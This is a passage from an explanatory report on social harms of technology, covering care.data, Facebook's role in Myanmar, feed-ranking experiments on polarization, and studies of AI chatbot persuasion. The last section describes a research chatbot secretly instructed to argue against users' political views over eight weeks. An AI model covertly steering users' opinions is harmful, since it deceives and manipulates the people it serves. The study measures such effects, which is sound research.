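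Her comparison draws attention to issues that no test of a model's answers covers, such as who owns the systems and how companies treat the workers who label their data. It is also openly polemical, and a fair assessment would include the differences between railways and AI. For example, a railway company controlled the only track between two towns, whereas anyone can download some capable AI models and run them independently. The railway precedent is good evidence that power over infrastructure can stay concentrated for decades, but much weaker evidence that the same will happen with AI.

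### Consultation and the failure of care.data

In a consultation, the assessor asks people a project could affect what they expect of it, what they fear and what would make it acceptable. If the organizers have already settled everything, the consultation serves only as publicity. The record should show who took part, what they objected to and what the organizers changed as a result.

England's care.data programme, a database project rather than an AI system, shows what can happen when public consultation goes wrong. A 2012 law allowed a public body to collect patient records from general practitioners every month, and practices had to supply them unless a patient opted out. The purposes included better care, research and economic growth. A public information campaign began, and within weeks the outcry was so strong that officials suspended the programme in February 2014. NHS England, which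 ran it, closed it in 2016.

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, explain the trouble by distinguishing legal authority from a *social licence*, meaning society's acceptance of an activity, which may depend on conditions beyond those set by law. The programme had legal authority and assumed it also had a social licence. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had claimed strong public support for research with medical records, but most of the evidence on patients' attitudes came from people who had agreed to a particular study, often of an illness they had an interest in. Such evidence is a poor guide to how people feel when a GP passes on everybody's records for purposes nobody has yet specified.

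The leaflet meant to inform patients went to households rather than individuals, and people could mistake it for junk mail. It mentioned care.data only when directing readers to a website, and included no opt-out form. It explained the benefits but not the risks, although the body collecting the data had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. GPs got no extra time or money to answer questions. Carter and colleagues also note that the public had few opportunities to influence the policy.

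Poor engagement was only one cause. *Care.data and access to UK health records* also faults the scheme's design, including weak protection of anonymity, an unsuitable opt-out and unclear criteria for access to the data. A friendlier leaflet would not have fixed these faults, but consultation could have helped if it had exposed them early and the organizers had then changed the scheme.

In Scotland, researchers and officials worked within existing law and based their rules on public engagement exercises. They could choose between consent, anonymization and official authorization according to each project's risk. Carter and colleagues offer this as a better model. The comparison suggests that public consultation may help, but Scotland's scheme also had a different legal basis, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of consultation.

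After the closure, Van Staa and colleagues wrote that failures in data-sharing projects had eroded public trust. By O'Neill's standard, some of that distrust was well placed, because the leaflet had left out a risk the organizers knew about.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The organizers of care.data failed to ask. In Myanmar, people told Facebook about the danger for years without being asked.

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet. The government opened the telephone market in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By mid-2018 the country had about 20 million Facebook users, most of whom used the internet mainly through Facebook. They read news there, complained about public services and organized peaceful protests. The government announced the president's resignation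 there. Others used Facebook to spread hatred of Muslims, above all the Rohingya, a minority concentrated in Rakhine State, where violence in June 2012 had killed at least 80 people.

BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) traces civil society groups' complaints to Facebook back to 2012. Reuters reconstructed the main contacts from interviews and messages.

| When | Who warned Facebook | What they raised | What followed |
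|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, documentary filmmaker | Online hate speech and false reports during the 2012 violence | A vice-president referred her to staff who, she said, could not deal with the problem |
| March–December 2014 | Matt Schissler, researcher | Hate speech, false rumours and fake accounts, with examples | The page he cited, which threatened genocide against Muslims, came down |
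| After July 2014 | Myanmar's government, through the consultant Chris Tun | False rumours before deadly riots in Mandalay | Facebook agreed to take reports by email, but officials had to translate posts into English |
| March 2015 | Schissler | A talk at headquarters on Facebook and anti-Muslim violence | More than a dozen employees attended |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of a technology hub in Yangon | A talk at headquarters on how people were misusing the platform | Madden is not sure what steps the company took |
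| April 2018 | Six Myanmar organizations | Mark Zuckerberg had credited Facebook's systems with catching messages that the groups said they had reported | Zuckerberg apologized |

The company could hardly have acted on most reports. In 2014 it had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, and in 2015 it had about four for 7.3 million active users. In one case, activists complained for six weeks about a post that called an aid worker a traitor before an employee explained that reviewers had rejected the report because it flagged the photograph instead of the comment above it.

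In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya communities, and about 700,000 people fled. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide, as ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports. According to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026), the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts.

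#### The 2018 assessment

Facebook commissioned and paid for a human rights assessment by BSR, a non-profit consultancy on business and human rights, which kept editorial control. Between May and September 2018, BSR's staff read documents, interviewed Facebook employees, visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people, including activists, officials and entrepreneurs. They started from the full list of internationally recognized rights and ranked the threats to them. For each threat, they asked how many people it could affect, how serious it would be and whether a remedy could return victims to the position they were in before the harm. They then considered how likely the threat was, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much Facebook could do about it.

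BSR found that Facebook had greatly widened freedom of expression in Myanmar, but that people were also using it to incite violence and to frighten activists, women and minorities into silence. Most of the people consulted thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. BSR recommended a company-wide human rights policy, enforcement figures for Myanmar, research into how hate speech spread, and a plan for the 2020 elections.

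BSR's most disputed finding concerns Facebook's responsibility for hate speech. The UN's principles for business distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and merely being linked to it through a product. BSR placed Facebook in the last category because users wrote the posts. But Facebook's feed algorithm ranked those posts, and BSR recommended research into how hate speech spread. Without that research, BSR had little basis for ruling out a contribution. Amnesty International later concluded that Facebook had amplified hate, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022).

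Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on an international law blog, objects that BSR's assessment looked to the future and dealt with past atrocities only in passing. Under the UN principles, companies should "identify and assess" harm, but BSR's stated aim was to "identify and prioritize" it. This criticism is fair, since BSR says its priorities concern the future. The post's claim that BSR ignored the category of direct links is wrong, since that is the category BSR applied.

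Several bodies have examined parts of the causal chain. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant" in 2018, but Silicon Republic quotes its statement that the extent to which posts led to real violence still needed independent study. The mission also read posts closely. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (Irving, 2018) describes a post in which the army's commander-in-chief called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job". The mission used it as part of the evidence for its findings of planning and genocidal intent. Other UN investigators later showed that the army had secretly run a network of hate pages. They analysed 43 of them, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

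There is strong evidence that organized hatred spread on Facebook in Myanmar, that the company had clear warnings and that hate speech contributed to the genocide. Nobody has measured how much less violence there would have been if the feed had ranked posts differently. Interviews and documents can't supply that figure, because there was no comparable country without Facebook's ranking.

#### What changed

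In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 individuals and organizations in Myanmar, including the military's commander-in-chief, and preserved the data from the accounts and pages it removed. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company's response to BSR, accepts that Facebook had not been doing enough before that year. By the time it was published, Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and had begun to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. Facebook's own systems found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. That percentage excludes hate speech that neither users nor Facebook found.

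Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, tested Facebook's current system between August 2025 and July 2026. Its researchers identified 232 posts that they judged serious enough to restrict under international law. They waited a month, during which over half the posts disappeared, then reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook accepted three of the reports. 15% of appeals succeeded, and more than a third of the 232 posts stayed online. The researchers picked posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so the figures don't measure how common hate speech is. They also can't show that Facebook's global cut in proactive moderation in January 2025 caused the result.

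#### What an assessment before market entry could have caught

Facebook had no office in Myanmar, and mobile operators drove much of its growth there, so it had no specific date of entry. An assessment would have needed another trigger, such as the operators' free-data offers or Facebook's first million users in the country.

Assessors studying Myanmar in late 2013 could have found most of the conditions that mattered. People had recently died in religious riots, and a Facebook page called the "Kalar Beheading Gang" already existed. Facebook's form for reporting abuse was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Many phones displayed Burmese with a non-standard encoding that made automated detection harder. Millions of people with little experience of judging online information were about to get internet access. From these conditions, assessors could have predicted that Facebook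 would be unable to control incitement in Burmese, but they could not have foreseen the army's covert network of pages or the date and scale of the 2017 attacks.

An assessment might not have changed much. By May 2015 Facebook had heard nearly all of this from Callan, Schissler and Madden, and it still hired reviewers slowly. An assessment would have helped only if someone with the power to delay the expansion, or to pay for reviewers first, had acted on it.

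### The case for methods that don't count

Critics of qualitative assessment point to weaknesses in these cases, including small samples, conclusions that depend on the interpreter, and causal claims that nobody can test. BSR's 60 interviewees included many activists and organizations, and one interviewee urged Facebook to meet people in villages outside the two largest cities.

Defenders reply that these methods discover harms that nobody had thought to measure, and evidence from Myanmar supports them. BSR learned that most users there passed posts on by copying and pasting the text instead of using the share button, so counting shares would have underestimated how far a rumour had travelled. It also heard that activists were censoring themselves, which leaves no posts to count. Human Rights Myanmar found that explicit calls for imminent violence were extremely rare among its 232 posts.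 Mockery, slurs and accusations against whole communities were far more common, and a system designed mainly to detect threats would miss most of them.

This reply justifies using qualitative work to decide what to count, but it doesn't justify using 60 interviews to estimate how often something happens. Once interviewees had mentioned copying and pasting, Facebook could have searched its own data for identical posts and measured how common the practice was among all 20 million users.

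## Experiments on social media feeds

Counting copied posts would show how far a rumour spread in Myanmar, but not whether it made any of its readers hate their neighbours. To find that out, researchers would need to know what the same readers would have felt if their feeds had been different. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare groups of people who saw different things. This comparison is difficult because users largely decide for themselves what they see.

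In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, asked US users of each feed to rank political issues, and calculated what share of each person's priorities were issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Among people who stayed on the feed they already used, this share averaged 43.3% on the algorithmic feed and 37.8% on the chronological one. The gap may be due to the algorithm or to differences between the two groups, since the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more interested in hard news.

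Random assignment removes this difficulty. A computer assigns each participant to a group at random, so the two groups are alike on average in age, education and party, and in unmeasured traits such as stubbornness. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would readily explain, the feed is the likely cause. Some participants go back to the feed they prefer despite their instructions. Researchers usually still count them with their assigned group, since people who disobey are not a random selection. As a result, the estimate tends to be a little smaller than the effect on those who complied.

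### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of experiments around the US presidential election (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15. The political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues published the experiment on feed ranking in *Science* in July 2023.

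Meta recruited participants in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. From 24 September to 23 December, some participants saw the newest posts first while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. Both groups answered surveys before and after the election.

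The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw. On Facebook it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The University of Texas at Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms in 2020* (2023) reports that posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences replaced them, and that political content increased overall. People also spent much less time on the platforms, and some moved to TikTok and YouTube.

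Their attitudes did not detectably change. Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in affective polarization, in how far apart people were on the issues, in what they knew about the election, or in whether they said they had voted. The economist Cunningham (2023) puts the effect on affective polarization in this experiment and two related ones at less than 0.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so this is a tiny shift.)

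A chronological feed is an awkward comparison, however, because it changes many things at once. Less incivility might make people warm to their opponents, and more untrustworthy political content might do the opposite, so the two effects could cancel out. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* adds that a feed of only friends' original posts, newest first, would probably perform very differently. Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short, and noted that people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends who had algorithmically ranked feeds.

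### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

While the experiment was running, Meta changed the feed that the control group was using by adding 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to the ranking, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report the measures.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another dataset from Meta and found that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They object that readers of the 2023 paper could conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation, when part of the protection came from measures that Meta later withdrew.

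Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same length. If the emergency measures had cut that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the algorithm would have shown about 78 without them. The algorithmic feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but the measures would account for nearly half of the difference. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, the measures covered only part of the experiment, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden some of their effect.

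Guess and colleagues had conceded in the paper that their results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative". This caveat answers part of the criticism. Random assignment still supports their comparison between the two feeds as they were that autumn, and readers of the caveat knew not to generalize to every possible ranking. But they could not tell from it that the control feed had changed partway through. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, *Science* published an editorial saying that the emergency efforts may have affected the paper's conclusions.

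Most of the argument has been about misinformation, but the measures against hostility may matter more for polarization. The full list of 63 measures is not public, but a leaked congressional memo describes twelve. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* explains that some of them demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's systems, that they contained hate speech or incitement. If these measures worked, the control group saw less hostility than usual, and the experiment would understate how much the usual algorithm divides people.

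*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the same project with the same baseline, reports an experiment with nearly 16,000 users. For three months around the election, Meta removed posts by repeat publishers of falsehoods from the feeds of half the participants. Their exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, yet none of the ten outcomes measured, including belief in false claims and polarization, changed on either platform. In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), the computer scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls this good science but points out that participants' feeds changed little. The average Facebook user lost about three of 250 posts a day. Sources counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught them at least twice, so the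 experiment did not measure the effects of misleading posts that nobody had checked.

#### Working with the company

Meta did much more than supply data for the project. The project appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to evaluate the collaboration. He described the studies as rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, and called the arrangement "independence by permission". The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over what they published.

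*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that other researchers cannot replicate findings that depend on a platform's own classifiers and categories. Bagchi and colleagues add that researchers must register their plans in advance, while a platform registers nothing and could improve its algorithm for as long as it knows it is being studied. They do not show that Meta introduced its emergency measures to influence the experiment, and the risk of unrest was reason enough for them. Not disclosing the change was still a serious fault, because outsiders had no way to notice it.

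On the other side, *It's the Algorithm* argues that studies designed with platforms are vital for understanding how ranking affects society. Only a company can alter the feeds in its phone app for tens of thousands of people and log what each of them saw. But companies rarely agree to this, as Tucker and Allen acknowledge in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. Tucker was one of the two academics who led the Meta project.

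### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to change feeds without the platform's permission. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed on X, sent it to a server for scoring and displayed it in a new order. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

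A large language model first picked out the political posts, then checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the posts participants saw, or about 17 of 158 on an average day.

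The 1,256 people who completed the study joined in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Everyone saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven, the extension changed the feeds of the treated participants. In one experiment (727 people, including controls), it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other (529 people, including controls), it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

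The day after the experiment ended, participants rated people from the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). In each case, the data are reasonably consistent with a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to more than four degrees.

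Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. In these surveys, anger and sadness also moved in the expected direction, by about five and four points out of 100 respectively. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to roughly three years of the national trend, which implies that Americans have been cooling towards the other party by about 0.7 degrees a year. The comparison helps convey the size of the effect, but readers may take it to mean that a week of re-ranking undoes three years of division. Nobody measured the participants' feelings again after the final survey, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the effects last.

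A 91% cut in hostile posts and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. If every hostile post had an equal effect, the cut should have had about four times the effect of the increase. The intervals are wide enough to allow for such a difference. The added posts may also have affected readers more than the average hostile post, since all of them matched the reader's own side.

Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, unlike in the imaginary feed, where insults won the most replies. Piccardi and colleagues think that ranking by engagement probably still amplifies hostility, because it amplifies politics in general. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that researchers found that an engagement-based algorithm amplified moral and emotional posts on Bluesky, a smaller network.

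The sample is limited to Democrats and Republicans (two thirds of them Democrats) who were willing to use X in a desktop browser and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. However, 74% of participants said they had not noticed any effect of the extension, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Warmth towards opponents is one of several standards for judging a feed. One of the eight attitudes was "biased evaluation of politicized facts", and someone has to decide which evaluations are biased. A platform that adopted this ranking might also move down furious posts from people whom officials had mistreated, which would make the feed worse by the standard of equal voice. The experiment measured how readers felt but not the effects on people whose posts were moved down.

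### Switching the algorithm on

Guess and colleagues took people off an algorithmic feed, and Piccardi and colleagues rearranged one. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people start using one. They worked without X's cooperation, relying on users' ability to choose their feed. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 6,043 active US users, randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and promised them $2.50 to stay on it and answer a second survey. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 did so.

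Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and the rest had used the chronological one, so random assignment produced two comparisons. Among 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, some switched to the algorithmic feed and the rest did not. Among 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed, some switched to the chronological one.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on gave an average of 42.5% of their policy priorities to issues that Republicans stress, compared with 37.8% for those who kept the chronological feed. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 8.7. It measures the change in the average share of each person's priorities, not the percentage of users who changed their minds. Scores were multiples of a third, which suggests that each person's score covered three priorities.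 If so, the algorithm added one Republican priority for about every seven people.

The table shows how far each outcome moved, in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of priorities that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
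| Holds anti-Zelensky views | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on is statistically significant at the usual 5% level except the last, which narrowly misses it. None of the effects of switching it off is significant. Testing many outcomes will produce some differences by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party identification and affective polarization did not change.

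The shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, communication researcher Judith Möller calls the effects small. She says they concern how people assess issues, and that the study does not show that media content can fundamentally alter political attitudes.

A move towards conservative priorities is value change, and an assessor's dislike of the direction does not make it corruption. A better standard would be that a company should not rank posts in a way that shifts its users' politics without their knowledge. By that standard, a shift of the same size to the left would be equally bad.

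### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry largely to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological one (27.3% against 21.5%) and more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%). Some users who switched it on began to follow conservative activists whose posts they had seen in it. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these activists' posts would keep appearing after the user turned the algorithm off.

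The researchers tested this by checking what the chronological feeds of participants who had switched the algorithm on would have contained. Those feeds would have had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change which accounts they followed.

Too small a sample does not readily explain why switching off had no effect, because the group that could switch off was three times as large as the group that could switch on. For policy priorities, the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +3.1 points for switching off. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the change would be about −4.7 points, far outside that range.

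A more serious problem is that the two groups had chosen different feeds beforehand. Random assignment makes the comparison within each group sound, but it can't make people who sought out a chronological feed resemble those who accepted the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They accept that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly when they lose it.

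The followed accounts probably explain only part of the persistence. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by 3.7 points, but it raised anti-Zelensky views by 7.4 points. The two figures come from partly different samples, since fewer than half the participants shared their account names. Still, some people seem to have changed their opinion without following anyone new, perhaps because opinions tend to stick once formed. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. An experiment that did this with the same people would test persistence directly and avoid comparing two groups who had chosen differently.

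Even so, the asymmetry affects how much we can conclude from the Facebook result. Facebook's participants had used an algorithmic feed for years before Guess and colleagues switched it off. One would expect no change if the algorithm had never affected their politics, but also if it had affected them long ago and left them with lasting opinions and a list of followed pages. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching off the algorithm on another platform, with no company involved, which makes it less likely that Meta's involvement explains the 2020 result.

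Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some further support, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Facebook users who deactivated their accounts in 2018 became less politically polarized. In 2020, six weeks without Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Supporters of compulsory assessment before release cite the asymmetry as a reason to test a feed before people get used to it.

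### Reconciling the findings on affective polarization

Switching feeds did not detectably alter affective polarization on Facebook, Instagram or X, but re-ranking hostile posts altered it on X within a week. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts they expected to make people dislike their opponents and removed nine tenths of them, whereas switching feeds affects such posts only incidentally. On X, the algorithm raised the share of political posts from 46.5% to 50.2%. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account but did not measure hostility.

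Guess and colleagues' chronological feed halved uncivil content, which is closer to what Piccardi and colleagues did, but it also showed users more political and untrustworthy content. Facebook is also much less political than the feeds Piccardi and colleagues studied. Posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what US adults saw on Facebook in the months around the election, whereas about a third of the posts that Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw were about politics or social issues. Removing most of the hostility from a feed that is mainly family photographs may have little effect.

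The studies also measured affective polarization differently. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the opposing party, while Gauthier and colleagues calculated it from ratings of both parties.

The numerical results conflict less than the headlines do. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, Cunningham's limit of 0.03 standard deviations equals 0.6 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues' interval for reduced exposure starts at 0.15 degrees, so a true effect of half a degree would be compatible with both sets of results. Together, the results are good evidence that a ranking designed to reduce hostility can warm people's feelings slightly for a few days. They do not establish how much of the existing hostility was caused by companies' ordinary ranking.

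### What experiments on individuals leave out

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while tens of millions of others kept their usual feeds. In the imaginary feed that rewarded insults, part of the damage came from people noticing what got read and sharpening their tone. Posters would not have noticed that a few hundred strangers in an experiment had mostly stopped seeing their insults, so they had no reason to write differently. If Piccardi and colleagues' ranking applied to everyone on X, politicians might tone down their posts, or find ways to be hostile that the classifier missed. Either response could matter more than the two-degree effect.

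The participants and the control group also live in the same country. If ranking has made politicians more aggressive, both groups see the result on television, so comparing the groups cannot reveal this effect.

Cunningham argues that small experimental effects are consistent with large aggregate ones, because small effects on individuals could add up over the years. Cunningham reports that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations every three months would be small enough to fit the Meta results, but would add up to 0.8 over ten years. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, a version of the same analysis, concludes that the 2020 experiments were not big enough to test the theory that social media has contributed substantially to polarization, but adds that there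 are other reasons to doubt the theory. One reason is that about half of the 40-year period had passed before Facebook existed.

Gauthier and colleagues' raw figures give some reason to think that the effects of the algorithmic feed level off instead of accumulating. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, users who had switched from the chronological feed held anti-Zelensky views about as often as those who had used the algorithmic feed all along (40.9% against 41.0%), and their policy priorities were nearly the same (42.5% against 43.3%). If the effects kept growing every month, the long-term users' figures should have been much higher. This is weak evidence, because the long-term users differed in other ways and might have started from a different point.

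The results also leave out people who never use X. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra notes that about 21% of US adults say they use the platform, but that these users include journalists and politicians, who carry what they see there into newspapers and parliaments. If an editor gives immigration more space because her feed is full of it, readers without an account get that emphasis too. A survey of users would at most record a change in the editor's opinion and would miss any change in those readers' opinions.

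Algorithmic feeds could harm journalism even if they changed nobody's opinions. News organizations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, but only 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. An outlet that loses more than half its visibility may lose subscribers, advertising and eventually reporters. Fact-finding would suffer because some stories would go uninvestigated. To detect this harm, researchers would have to track newsroom budgets and staff numbers over several years.

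The political scientist Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, doubts the value of one-off field experiments on online behaviour because feeds will probably change and the findings go out of date too quickly. Meta, for example, ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so nobody there could now rerun the experiment that removed repeat offenders' posts. Munger's point applies more to the exact figures from such experiments than to the mechanisms they identify. The political direction of X's algorithm depends on its owner and on what is popular there, but people will probably go on following accounts that an algorithm introduces to them.

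A platform could measure some of the missing effects by changing the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen cities. Local politicians and newspapers would then have a reason to adapt, and researchers could study their behaviour as well as residents' opinions. But national figures would still write for the whole country, and people in the other cities would read their posts. Randomly assigning whole countries would largely solve that problem, but there are too few comparable countries for random assignment to even out the differences between them.

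## Persuasion experiments with chatbots

A chatbot's effect on opinions is easier to isolate than a feed's, because a conversation involves one user and takes a few minutes. In a typical experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "The UK should raise the state pension age." Researchers then randomly assign each participant to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control conversation about something non-political. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the change has lasted.

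If average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 rises from 40 to 53 among people who heard the arguments, and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the effect is 12 points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a quarter of the people may have moved 48 points while the rest did not move. Researchers also report effects in percentage points, as the rise in the share of people who support a policy. That number can be much larger than the average movement on the scale if many people started just short of supporting the policy.

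### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 295 human persuaders in written conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, winners of an online persuasion tournament and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses, but AI was still more persuasive. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinion by 6.9 points out of 100 compared with the control group. AI moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5).

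The debaters were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at key moments. They still did worse than the full AI, and only tied with a version limited to human speed and message length. The limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, so its advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information. The chat software stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them more than a real campaign would.

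In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. According to the revised analysis of November 2026, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The first version, in June, gave 6.4 and 17.2 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect. Changes of opinion produced by humans and by AI had also faded substantially after five to ten months.

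### Eight weeks of covert argument

Those participants had agreed to have a conversation for pay. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how a chatbot could influence people who mostly used it for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

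For eight weeks, one of three groups used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The chatbot could do so once per conversation, in a sentence or two, if the user had brought up a related topic such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued against each user's view throughout.

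| | Movement in standard deviations | Movement on a five-point scale | Extra people taking the chatbot's side on a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 percentage points (95% interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

The 21 points are a share of people. The lowest and highest answers on a five-point scale are four steps apart, so a shift of 0.49 is about 12 points out of 100. That is close to what AI achieved against the canvassers, but the comparison is rough. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against nearly everyone's existing opinion, which left more room for change.

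Covert persuasion was weak partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers added an economic news story and suggested economic topics partway through to create more openings. Even for people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is also a weaker argument than a discussion, and the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

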